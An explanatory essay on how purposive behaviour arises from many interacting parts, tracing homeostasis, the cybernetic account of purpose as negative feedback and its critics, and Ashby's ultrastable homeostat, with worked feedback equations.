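# How purposive behaviour can arise from many interacting parts: homeostasis, self-organisation and dissipative systems

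## The question and the terms it needs

Behaviour is purposive, or goal-directed, when it reaches or keeps a certain condition from many starting points and despite disturbances. For example, the core of the human body stays close to 37 °C on a winter street and in a warm office, during sleep and during a run, because sweat glands, muscle fibres, small blood vessels and nerve cells keep it there. A sweat gland secretes when signals arrive along its nerve, and a muscle fibre contracts when its own nerve fires. Neither contains anything that represents the temperature of the whole body. Since the 1920s, physiologists, engineers, physicists and philosophers have worked on how a system of many such parts, none of which has the system's goal, can behave as if it pursued one.

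The older account of how the body regulates its temperature, still in use, puts the goal in one place. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* (2020) describes a "thermostat" in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, which receives readings from around the body and uses a set point to coordinate the responses. If that is right, one component holds the target, and there is much less to explain.

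Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, sets out the alternative, which owes much to the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky. In this account, the body has several separate loops. Each runs from temperature-sensitive nerve cells, through relays in the nervous system, to one kind of response, and each has its own threshold. While body temperature lies between the innermost thresholds, no loop is active. If it falls below the first threshold, blood vessels in the skin narrow, which uses little energy. If it falls further, shivering starts, which uses a lot. The response that uses less energy comes first because of the thresholds alone, without a central controller. The loops stay coordinated because each changes body temperature, to which all the others respond. Body temperature settles where the opposing influences on it cancel, which Imeri calls a balance point.

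The older account explains fever as a rise in the set point. The newer one explains it as a shift in the thresholds, which moves the balance point too. Both accounts fit the fact that a feverish patient shivers under a blanket while an overheated marathon runner sweats, so fever alone cannot show which is right. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, also treats 37 °C as a balance point, but notes that signals from the skin, the viscera and the core still come together in the brain. The newer account therefore removes the single stored target but keeps the brain's role.

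### Four questions

The example raises four questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others untouched.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, describe two signs of goal-directed behaviour. Plasticity is the tendency to head for the goal from any starting point, and persistence is the tendency to return to that course after a disturbance. A bacterium in a pond shows both when it climbs a food gradient from wherever it starts and resumes the climb after bumping into a grain of sand. Body temperature also shows both, but so does a pendulum with a little friction. Philosophers have proposed rival definitions of goal-directedness since 1950, partly to deal with such awkward cases.

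Which mechanism produces the behaviour is a separate question. The thermostat account and the loop account both fit the shivering patient, but they differ on how the nerves are connected. Temperature readings cannot settle which account is right, because that depends on finding out what each nerve does.

Another question is where the goal comes from, such as why the body maintains 37 °C and not 30. Marino offers a rough calculation, which assumes that the surroundings of early primates averaged about 25 °C and that the body's heat production rises by about 8.6 per cent for each degree of warming. The gap between a core temperature T and the surroundings is T − 25, and one more degree of core temperature widens it by a factor of (T − 24)/(T − 25). Setting that factor equal to 1.086 gives a T of about 36.6. Marino presents this as a plausibility argument only, and it is a weak one, because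 the result is always the assumed outside temperature plus 11.6 degrees. Assuming 20 °C would give a body temperature of 31.6 °C.

Most writers on the origin of goals ask more generally what could give a system a goal at all. The answer is easy for a room thermostat, because people built it and set its dial. For organisms, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an online entry by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, appeals to natural selection, which eliminated organisms that were not directed at survival. *Biological agency*, an article in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, likewise holds that evolved feedback mechanisms are a sufficient explanation. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, grounds the difference between success and failure in the organism's continuing self-maintenance rather than in how selection acted on its ancestors.

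The remaining question is for whom the goal matters. A thermostat works as well in an empty house as in a full one, and if the boiler fails, any occupants are worse off but the thermostat is not. A human body is itself in danger when its core temperature leaves the range of roughly 35 to 40 °C, so the goal could be called the body's own in a way that the room's temperature is never the thermostat's own. Whether this is literally true depends on what one thinks a system must be like before anything can go well or badly for it.

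### States, attractors and feedback

Philosophers call the goal that a thing serves its final cause. Explaining things by their final causes has an old difficulty, because the goal lies in the future, and a state that does not yet exist cannot act on the present. Often the goal is never reached. Babcock and McShea point out that squirrels eat most acorns before they can grow into oaks.

Heylighen (*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, 2022) argues that ordinary causes are enough to explain purposive behaviour, provided we take a goal to be a certain kind of attractor. The term "attractor" comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to fixed rules, and explaining it requires a few other terms.

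The state of a system is the list of values of its variables at one moment. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the speed. The path the state takes over time is a trajectory. An attractor is a state to which the system returns from all nearby states, and its basin is the set of all starting states whose trajectories lead there. A marble in a bowl has an attractor at the bottom, and the basin extends to the rim.

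An attractor can also be a cycle. For example, thermostats commonly correct a large error and then settle into a small, steady oscillation around the setting, as W. Ross Ashby observes in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He also warns that a system in a steady state is not necessarily idle, since a muscle holding constant tension is still burning fuel.

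These terms remove most of the difficulty about the future. The present state and the rule together fix what happens next, and under this rule trajectories from a whole region run to the same place. The system recovers from a disturbance unless the disturbance pushes its state out of the basin, as when a body cools so far that shivering stops. Heylighen adds that the attractor must lie far from equilibrium, meaning that the system needs a supply of energy to remain there. A living body meets that condition, but the marble does not. The same equations fit two descriptions of a stable system. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of lecture slides on Ashby's work, notes that such a system can look like a thing blindly obeying its nature or like one with great skill at recovering from disturbance.

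Feedback is present when a chain of effects leads back to where it began. In negative feedback, the returning effect reduces the original deviation. In positive feedback, it increases the deviation, usually causing what Ashby calls a runaway, in which even the smallest disturbance grows each time it goes round the circuit.

Later sections also rely on the distinction between linear and nonlinear systems. In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes and add up, so doubling a disturbance doubles the response. Sweating that begins only above a threshold is nonlinear. Linear systems are easy to solve, but their range of behaviour is limited. They cannot have two separate attractors, and when they are unstable, nothing in the equations stops the growth. The nonlinear rule x′ = x − x³, where x′ is the rate at which x changes, has two attractors. If x starts slightly above 0, it grows,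 but the x³ term increasingly offsets the growth and x settles at 1. If x starts slightly below 0, it settles at −1. The positive numbers are the basin of 1 and the negative numbers are the basin of −1, so a tiny difference in starting values near 0 can decide which attractor the system reaches.

### Stability that belongs to no part

The parts of such a system, its components, each follow a local rule and have no representation of what the whole achieves. Ashby shows why a whole can be stable without containing any component that stabilises it.

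One of Ashby's examples is a gas thermostat in which a capsule swells with heat and pushes a lever that turns the gas tap. The designer has to know which way each of the six links works: whether heat makes the capsule expand or shrink, which way the expansion moves the lever, which way the lever moves the tap, and so on until the flame warms the capsule again. If the parts were assembled at random, there would be an even chance of a heater that turns itself up as the room gets hotter. Reversing any one link would make a stable device unstable, so stability is not a property of any single link.

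Two equations make the point exactly. Let x and y be the deviations of two parts from their resting values, and let the parts act on each other like this:

x′ = −x + ay
y′ = −y + bx

The numbers a and b give the strength of the two links. Each part is stable on its own, because with the other fixed at 0, its deviation shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in each unit of time. If the parts are joined with a = b = 2 and both deviations start at 0.01, each part pushes the other up faster than the other can return to 0, and both deviations reach about 1.5 after five units of time. With y fixed, x settles at ay, and with x fixed, y settles at bx. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies a deviation by ab, so the deviation grows when ab is greater than 1. (Solving the equations confirms this. For positive ab, the deviations combine into two patterns that change at the rates −1 + √(ab) and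 −1 − √(ab), and the first rate is positive exactly when ab is greater than 1.) If one of the links is reversed, so that a = 2 and b = −2, the same two parts form a stable pair.

It works in the other direction as well:

x′ = x + 2y
y′ = −2x − 2y

With y fixed at 0, the first part is unstable, and any deviation in x grows without limit. When the two parts are coupled, the pair is stable. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, x rises at first, as it would alone, but this drives y below zero, and a negative y pulls x back down. After peaking at about 1.18, x falls past zero and settles towards it in shrinking oscillations. Each full oscillation takes about 4.7 units of time and leaves less than a tenth of the deviation. Trying to steady the system by holding y fixed would therefore make x unstable.

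Ashby works through a similar pair, x′ = x + 2y and y′ = −2x − 3y, which is also stable. Ashby then weakens the link from y to x, changing the first equation to x′ = x + y, and the pair becomes unstable even though nothing inside either part has changed. In another of Ashby's examples, both subsystems are unstable alone but the whole is stable, which requires at least three variables. Predicting what the whole will do therefore requires knowing how the parts connect and how strongly, as well as how each part behaves alone.

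### Relatively free components under constraint

A constraint is anything that narrows what a component can do, such as a boundary, a channel, or a coupling like the links in the equations above. In these systems, a constrained component still follows its own rule rather than one imposed by the whole. When Ashby joins two systems, a quantity that an experimenter could previously have set by hand in one of them now takes its value from a variable in the other. This, in Ashby's words, "does no violence to each system's internal activities". The component responds by the same rule as before, but to the other system's variable instead of the experimenter's setting.

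The first pair shows how much coupling can narrow the joint behaviour. Without links, x and y change independently. With a = b = 2, the difference between them shrinks to 5 per cent of its size within one unit of time, wherever they began. After that they move almost as one quantity, although neither equation includes a rule for matching the other. At this setting they move away from 0 together. With a = b = 0.5 they draw together more slowly, and both return to 0. The components are relatively free in the sense that each keeps its own rule, while the coupling leaves only some of their joint behaviours possible.

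The word "relatively" matters in that phrase. Babcock and McShea argue that freedom is always freedom with respect to something in particular. Their example is a helium balloon drifting about a room. The skin carries the gas along, so on average the atoms go where the balloon goes, but each atom can still wander anywhere within the skin. Even if every collision follows strictly from physical law, the atoms are free with respect to the balloon.

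When constraints of this kind arise from the interactions themselves, people speak of self-organisation, the appearance of order in a whole through the interaction of its parts, without an outside plan. A flock turns together although each bird responds only to its neighbours. *Control of genes by self-organizing multicellular interaction networks* (2026) cautions that every self-organising system also has external constraints and needs energy from outside, which it dissipates, so the "self" is a matter of degree. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) suggests that a formal definition may be hard to reach, since people do not agree on what counts as a system, as organisation or as a self. It recommends asking when the description is useful.

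Self-organisation and goal-directedness can each occur without the other, though they often occur together and are easily confused. A snowflake organises itself but does nothing to restore an arm that breaks off. A thermostat is goal-directed, in that it returns a room to a set temperature, but an engineer arranged its parts.

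## 1926 to 1953: homeostasis, and purpose as negative feedback

Most cells in an animal have no direct contact with the outside world and are surrounded by fluid that seeps from the blood. In the mid-nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard called the blood and this fluid the internal environment. He held that an animal can move between heat and cold, or go a day without food, because the conditions around its cells change so little. A history of the idea, *From Claude Bernard to Walter Cannon. Emergence of the concept of homeostasis* (2008), credits Bernard with the view that the body actively stabilises its states against outside disturbances. Lawrence Henderson and J. S. Haldane revived this view, and in 1926 the American physiologist Walter Cannon gave it the name homeostasis, which means keeping certain variables within limits by activity that opposes disturbances.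 Cannon used the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the variables still vary within their limits.

Cannon also reasoned that a body constantly exchanges material with its surroundings, so if some quantity in it holds steady, something is probably keeping it steady. He therefore suggested, as a rule of thumb, that researchers who find an influence that raises the quantity should look for another that lowers it.

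### Blood sugar, step by step

Before breakfast, a healthy adult has about 70 to 100 milligrams of glucose in every 100 millilitres of blood. That comes to four or five grams in the whole circulation, roughly a teaspoonful. A large bowl of pasta can deliver 75 grams, and the brain alone burns about five grams an hour, so the level could not stay in that range for long without regulation.

After the pasta, glucose enters the beta cells of the pancreas. As more enters, these cells burn more fuel, which changes the voltage across their membranes and makes them release the hormone insulin. Insulin causes muscle and fat cells to take up glucose. It also causes liver cells to store glucose as glycogen, a starch-like reserve, and to release less glucose into the blood. As blood glucose falls, less enters the beta cells and they release less insulin. In a healthy person, the level is usually back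 under 140 milligrams within two hours.

Between meals, neighbouring alpha cells raise blood sugar by secreting glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver break down its glycogen and, when that runs low, build new glucose. According to Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, Bernard discovered in 1848 that the liver releases glucose into the blood, and in 1855 that a liver he had cut out and washed produced sugar. If blood sugar drops below about 70 milligrams, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which also makes the liver release sugar. Cannon's laboratory demonstrated this response in cats in 1924. The researchers cut the nerves to the heart, so that adrenaline in the blood could speed it up but nerve signals could not, and then injected insulin. When blood sugar had fallen to roughly 70 milligrams, the heart began to beat faster.

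None of these cells stores the normal range. A beta cell responds to the glucose that enters it, and a liver cell to the hormones that reach it. Blood glucose settles where release and uptake balance, as body temperature does in Imeri's account, and a change in one component can shift that level. For example, people born with one faulty copy of the gene for glucokinase, the enzyme that starts a beta cell's use of glucose, have a fasting level of about 100 to 145 milligrams per decilitre for life. After meals, their glucose returns to that level much as other people's returns to theirs.

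Cannon's *The wisdom of the body* (1932) describes how the body regulates sugar, water, oxygen, temperature and several other quantities. Its examples were strong evidence that opposing mechanisms can hold a variable steady. They did not yet amount to a theory of purpose, and Cannon mostly left aside how animals act to get things outside their bodies.

### From gun-laying to a theory of purpose

Engineers had been building feedback devices for two thousand years by then. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Cziko's book, starts with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who used a float to keep the water in a clock at a constant level, much as a toilet cistern does. When a steam engine sped up, the spinning weights in James Watt's governor of 1788 swung outwards and reduced the engine's steam supply. In 1927, Harold Black of Bell Laboratories used negative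 feedback to steady telephone amplifiers. The same basic laws govern all three devices, although an amplifier has no float or spinning weights.

Work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War connected these devices with purpose. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor that would use tracking data to work out where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the narrowing of a gap, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells. Wiener's friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, had spent more than a decade in Cannon's department at Harvard. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist in the same circle, later wrote in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several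 Extensions* that the body's loops and the engineers' loops both carried information around a circuit, and that energy considerations were immaterial.

The result was *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a seven-page essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). They proposed to study any object, living or not, purely by its inputs and outputs, ignoring what it is made of and how its parts fit together. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They then classified behaviour with a series of yes-or-no questions, each applied only to behaviour that got a "yes" to the previous one.

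| Division | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a running cat | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a clock, a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | Feedback, or "teleological": the same torpedo | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
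| Does the object act on where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat heading off a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Predictions in this scheme differ in order. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the stone's path as well. Shooting with a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

The second division matters most here. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock has a use and moves in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend toward a final condition. A gun also has a use, but it can be fired as readily at random as at a target. The torpedo is different because the target affects its course. If the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, and it reaches the ship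 from many starting positions.

The third division is less consistent. The essay states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it classes the snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, since the strike is over before a nerve signal from the eye could correct it. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) suggests that the essay uses "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the frog sets off the strike, whereas signals from the ship guide the torpedo all the way to its target.

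Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology, or explanation by goals, had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require future causes. Cziko's chapter takes their answer to be that present causes have present effects in a circle, so that the gap between the torpedo's heading and the ship's bearing moves the rudder now. But their paper describes purposefulness as "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas takes this to mean that purpose is part of describing behaviour from outside, while cause is part of studying what is inside, so the two cannot compete. If so, the paper classifies purposeful things more than it explains them. The explanation lies in the feedback loop, and finding a loop requires examining the inside of the object, which the paper's method rules out.

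### The spilled glass

Feedback can also make a movement miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that steers towards a moving light. It overshoots badly, turns back even harder and overshoots on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients moved like this. Rosenblueth answered at once that this happened in purpose tremor, a well-known condition often associated with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Patients with purpose tremor show no obvious disorder of movement at rest. But when they lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

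Correcting an error can make it larger if the correction is too strong. Suppose each correction is g times the error, so that the new error is (1 − g) times the old one. Starting from an error of 10, g = 0.5 gives errors of 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so the system approaches its goal even though each correction is too small to remove the whole error. With g = 2.5, the errors are −15, 22.5 and −33.75, so the system moves further from its goal even though each correction is in the right direction.

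After n corrections, the error is (1 − g)ⁿ times its starting value, so it shrinks towards zero only when g is between 0 and 2. At g = 1, a single correction removes it. Between 1 and 2, the system overshoots each time, but by less and less. A negative g is positive feedback, so g = −0.5 gives errors of 15, 22.5 and 33.75, the same sizes as for g = 2.5 but all on one side.

Delay makes the limits tighter. Suppose that each correction responds to the error one step earlier, as it might if information about the error took time to arrive, and that the error is 10 for the first two steps. With g = 1, which was perfect without the delay, the errors run 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on for ever. They die away only if g is below 1. The errors persist because a correction for an error on one side arrives when the system is already moving towards the other. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe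 poorly damped feedback as becoming positive instead of negative at certain frequencies of oscillation.

The likeness between patient and machine led them to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test this hypothesis, but the likeness alone is weak evidence for it. Corrections that are either too strong or too late produce swings of this kind, so we cannot tell from the tremor alone what the injury has damaged, or even whether the cerebellum normally makes the corrections.

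### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, after Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had made the essay's ideas famous. Some of his complaints concern definitions. He points out that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a motionless object with other things moving around it is behaving. He adds that the essay never defines "correlation", which in ordinary use covers almost any relation between two things.

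Nahas recounts two of Taylor's examples of things that the essay's loose definition counts as purposeful. A roulette wheel with a weight on one side comes to rest in a definite position, and a clock that breaks down at midnight on the first of January ends its movement in a definite correlation with an event. Taylor also objected to tying goals to things in the environment, since people look for things that are not there. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had made the same point in 1918 with the example of someone hunting for a pin where there is no pin.

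Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). They conceded one point. According to Nahas, they revised their scheme to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass needle and Taylor's weighted roulette wheel as examples. But they kept their method, insisting that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of the thing acting. Their best argument concerned a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the car is driven by a human being or by mechanical sense organs and controls.

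They also complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose. Taylor accepted the criticism and gave one in a rejoinder. He held that behaviour is purposive when the agent desires a future state of affairs, believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about, and therefore behaves that way. The desire and the belief can be unconscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor argued that people know their own purposes without watching their own behaviour, and that anyone who identifies the "goal" of a lifeless object brings in human purposes without acknowledging it.

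The objection about motionless objects fails because the later divisions of the scheme exclude such cases. The stopped clock refutes the definition of a goal as a final condition, but not the account of purpose as negative feedback. If someone moves the clock's hands to ten past twelve, nothing returns them to midnight, whereas a torpedo that a wave knocks off course turns back towards the ship.

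The roulette wheel is harder to deal with. A weighted wheel returns from any position, and so does a compass needle. For small deflections, the force returning the needle is proportional to its deviation, just as the correction in the calculation above is proportional to the error. An observer who looks only at inputs and outputs therefore has no good reason to call one feedback and not the other. The 1943 requirement that the object supply its own energy had at least excluded such things. Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply admitted passive purposeful behaviour, and so lost this way of excluding them. Heylighen's condition that a goal must lie far from equilibrium in effect excludes them again.

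The missing pin is also a problem for the essay, because no signals can come from a goal that does not exist. A similar problem arises with a room thermostat and with blood sugar, since neither 20 °C nor a normal blood sugar level is an object that can be pointed to. The signal comes from the actual temperature or blood sugar level, and the target is implicit in how the device or the body responds to it. Locating the goal in the system's own organisation is the obvious repair and a good one, but it requires abandoning the rule against looking inside the system.

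Taylor's alternative also has serious drawbacks. If purpose requires desire and belief, then neither shivering nor the release of insulin has a purpose, however reliably they restore what a disturbance has upset. It also explains purpose by mental states that are already directed at goals, so it doesn't explain how goals arise from parts without goals. Each side was partly right about the car. The feedback description explains how the car stays behind the man equally well with or without a driver, but it doesn't identify who wants the man dead. In the driverless case, that is whoever built or sent the car. Philosophers have since proposed other tests for purpose, some of which are meant to avoid both the problem of the missing object and any reliance on a mind.

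### Jonas on need

In 1953, the philosopher Hans Jonas raised an objection that the cyberneticists could not have answered by changing their definitions. As Nahas summarises it, they confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. A torpedo, for example, serves the purpose of the navy that fires it, but it gains nothing by reaching the ship and is destroyed when it succeeds.

Jonas thought that joining sensing and moving by feedback left out need, which is the reason an animal acts at all. An animal constantly uses itself up and has to take in material to replace what it loses. A feedback machine still exists when it stands idle, but an organism has to keep going to exist, so it has a concern for the outcome that the machine lacks.

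A robot that has to find a socket before its battery runs out would not refute Jonas's distinction, because it stays intact with a flat battery and will start again when somebody plugs it in. Living things fit the distinction less neatly than Jonas suggested. A dried tardigrade, an animal less than about a millimetre long, can stop almost all its chemical activity for years and resume when it gets wet. Still, the tardigrade made the structure that survives the drying and must keep remaking it once active again, while the robot's circuits were made in a factory.

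Jonas's objection succeeds against the claim that finding the ship is the torpedo's own purpose. It has no force against feedback as a mechanism, since Jonas could accept everything about how the torpedo finds the ship. By Jonas's criterion, a body that regulates its blood sugar or temperature does have a purpose of its own, because the cells that do the regulating die if regulation fails for long enough. In the 1970s, biologists and philosophers returned to the question of whether chemical self-renewal is enough to give a system needs.

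### What the designer supplied

In *The Things We Do*, Cziko observes that the index of Cannon's book has no entry for "purpose", and that the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* includes the word only in "purpose tremor". Cziko complains that nobody had yet explained where the purpose in such a system comes from or how the system represents it.

The torpedo's makers chose its goal, as a room thermostat's makers do, and they also had to choose wiring that would reach it. One reversed link would make the torpedo miss, just as it would make Ashby's gas thermostat fail. So would too strong an amplifier, because g would exceed 2 and the torpedo would weave ever more widely. The theory explains why a loop with a suitable g reaches its goal, but not how the loop comes to have a suitable g.

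Natural selection can explain the feedback loop between the pancreas and the liver, but it works over generations, and a single animal can also develop arrangements that its ancestors never had. Perry saw the importance of this in 1917, long before cybernetics. As Nahas recounts, Perry denied that a thermostat responds for the sake of the result, and thought that such language fits only an animal that has tried various actions and adopted one because it worked. In 1948, Ashby built a machine that partly met this condition by changing its own connections at random until it became stable.

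## 1948 to now: the homeostat and the search for a stable state

A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it like a mouse or walk almost into it. An experienced cat lies where its skin is neither cold nor scorched, moves back when the fire burns up and moves closer when it dies down. The experienced cat's behaviour is ordinary negative feedback on skin temperature. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby asks how the cat acquires this feedback, since kittens do not have it at birth and the nerve cells that must produce it have no direct contact with the fire.

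Giving each nerve cell a rule that is right in itself would not work, because whether a cell's signal is correct depends on what the rest of the body and its surroundings are doing. Ashby's example is an engine driver who closes the throttle at a red light by bending an elbow. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens the throttle. No single cell has the information to tell these cases apart, and under Ashby's solution, ultrastability, none needs it. Ashby calls a variable essential if it must stay within limits for the animal to survive. When an essential variable is in danger of leaving its limits, the animal's connections change, and they keep changing until the danger has passed.

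### Rejecting what fails

Ashby divides the variables of the animal and its surroundings into two groups. The main variables are the ones an observer would watch, such as the cat's position and the temperature of its skin. The step-functions hold one value for a time and then jump to another, as a light switch does. They determine how the main variables act on one another. Each combination of step-function values therefore gives one "field", Ashby's word for the complete set of trajectories the main variables can follow, and the field changes when a step-function jumps.

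The main variables, in turn, determine when each step-function jumps. The values that trigger a jump are called its critical states. In an animal, these must surround the normal range of the essential variables but lie inside the fatal limits, so that the jump happens before the animal dies.

The pair of equations from the opening section, x′ = −x + ay and y′ = −y + bx, can form a small ultrastable system. Here a is fixed at 2, b is the step-function, and the critical states are at a deviation of 1 in either direction. The pair is stable when ab is less than 1, so b must be below 0.5, though this threshold isn't built into the system. If b starts at 2 and both deviations start at 0.01, they grow together and reach 1 after about 4.6 units of time, which makes b jump. If b jumps to 1.5, ab is 3, so the deviations keep growing and b jumps again. Once b lands on a value such as −2, both deviations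 die away, so b stays there.

There has to be a pause between jumps. If b goes straight from 2 to −2, x still climbs to about 1.08 before it turns, and takes about a third of a unit of time to come back within the limit. Another jump during that time would replace a setting that works. Too long a pause is also dangerous, because a bad setting could do damage before the next jump.

No component compares one field with another, and a new setting is no better on average than the one it replaces. Selection happens only because bad fields, unlike good ones, lead to the critical states that cause them to be replaced. A surviving field can still be poor, for instance if it holds a variable just short of a critical state. Ashby argued that such fields do not last when there are small random disturbances. A disturbance that is harmless to a system resting in the middle of its range can push one resting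 near the edge into a critical state, which restarts the search.

Ashby saw the same process in Stentor, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist Herbert Jennings had studied. When Jennings let a stream of carmine grains drift onto a Stentor, it bent to one side. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Jennings had concluded that an animal keeps changing its behaviour until something relieves it, and Ashby supplied a mechanism. That mechanism fits Stentor only loosely, because Stentor usually goes through its responses in the same order, starting with the ones that interrupt its feeding least. This looks more like an inherited sequence, similar to the thresholds that make the body narrow its blood vessels before it shivers, than a random search.

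### Four magnets and a table of random numbers

Ashby tested this reasoning with his 1948 machine, the homeostat. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that can swing to either side. The angles of the magnets are the main variables. Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on where the magnet points. A valve turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre. The current flows to coils in the other three units, where it pushes their magnets one way or the other. A further coil lets each unit act on itself.

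A reversing switch sets each link's direction, and a dial sets its strength. Ashby could set these by hand or replace them with a rotary stepping switch with 25 positions. He took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. With one stepping switch per unit, the four units have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of settings. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, its current becomes strong enough to close a relay. The unit's stepping switch then moves one position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

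The simplest test used one unit, with its output returning to its own magnet through the stepping switch. When Ashby pushed the magnet aside, it went back to the centre. He then reversed the connection, so that any deviation grew. The magnet ran out to the limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When Ashby reversed the connection again, the switch went through three unstable settings before a fourth brought the magnet back.

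In a test with two units, Ashby controlled the link from the first to the second, and the stepping switch controlled the link back. When he reversed his link, the magnets swung further and further out until the switch reversed the other link. The two reversals cancelled out, so the loop was stable again. Ashby compares this with an automatic pilot connected to an aircraft's ailerons the wrong way round, which would keep making every roll worse. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but it would change its connections as the roll grew and could save the aircraft if a good setting came up soon enough.

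Ashby also tried complications that he had not thought of while building the machine. In one test he connected three units, waited until they were stable, and then tied two of the magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they could only move as one. The system became unstable, and the stepping switches moved until they reached a combination that was stable with the fibre in place. When Ashby removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new combination had relied on it. The machine could adapt to the fibre without a component for detecting it, because the search depended only on how the magnets moved, which the fibre changed.

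In another test, Ashby acted as a trainer. He pushed the first magnet and required the second to move the opposite way. Whenever it moved the same way, he forced the third magnet to its limit, which made the stepping switches move. After two of these punishments, the second magnet moved as required, and it kept doing so in later trials. Ashby had become part of the feedback loop, and the machine now met a goal that he had chosen.

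Wiener ranked this random mechanism among the great philosophical contributions of the time. He explained that in a machine with a haphazard structure, some patterns of activity last and others soon destroy themselves. After a while, mostly lasting patterns remain, just as natural selection leaves mostly organisms that suit their surroundings. The machine then looks purposeful, although nobody built it for a purpose. On this account, purpose arises during a search for homeostasis and need not exist beforehand.

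Ashby set the homeostat's goal before any search began, by building relays that close when a magnet turns about 45 degrees. The search produced connections that keep the magnets within this limit. Nobody had designed those connections, but the search could not have produced the limit itself.

### What sets the goal

Ashby knew this, and showed how easily the goal can change while the search stays the same. Suppose an ultrastable device acts on an outside quantity A to keep its sensor's signal between 0 and 10. If the signal is 5A − 20, it is in that range when A is between 4 and 6, so the device will change its connections until they hold A near 5. With a sensor that sends 5A + 5 instead, the same device will hold A near 0. Likewise, a light-seeking device will go to red places with a red filter over its eye and to green places with a green one.

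The search is useless if the critical states are misplaced. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. She broke her arm as a baby without complaint, crawled over rocks until her hands and knees lost their skin, and leaned against a hot stove until her mother smelt burning flesh. Her ability to learn seemed normal, but the damage triggered no change in her behaviour. The search also fails against sudden danger. If a particular state released a spring that dragged the magnets to their limits, a homeostat approaching that state would do nothing to avoid it.

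Di Paolo questions the idea of an essential variable. If a variable is essential, the animal should die when it leaves its limits, and if the animal survives, it is hard to see in what sense the variable was essential. Ashby removes the contradiction by placing the critical states inside the fatal limits. Heat on the skin, for example, can trigger a change long before the body is in danger. But the trigger is then a warning sign, and something has to make sure that the warning goes with the danger. Ashby did this himself in the homeostat. In an animal, natural selection is the obvious candidate, because it eliminates lineages whose warnings come too late.

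Ashby lists six things that an animal's genes would have to provide. The animal and its surroundings must together determine what happens next, and the whole must be active. The species needs essential variables and a supply of step-functions. The critical states of the step-functions must all be alike and in the right relation to the limits of the essential variables. Ashby argues that this list does not grow with the size of the system. Stabilising a linear system of a thousand variables by hand means adjusting at least a thousand quantities correctly, whereas the six requirements only need repeating from part to part.

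### Whether animals must work this way

Ashby argued that animals, like the homeostat, have to be ultrastable. If a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test the next morning, something must have changed overnight. It must also have stayed constant during each series of tests, because the results within each series were regular, so it behaved as a step-function. The same reasoning applies to any animal that changes from one regular way of behaving to another.

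This shows that something in the animal undergoes a lasting change, but not that the change is random or triggered by failure. An animal that worked out the right connection in advance, or approached it gradually, would also end with a lasting change. To establish randomness and the role of failure, Ashby adds the premise that the animal adapts by trial and error.

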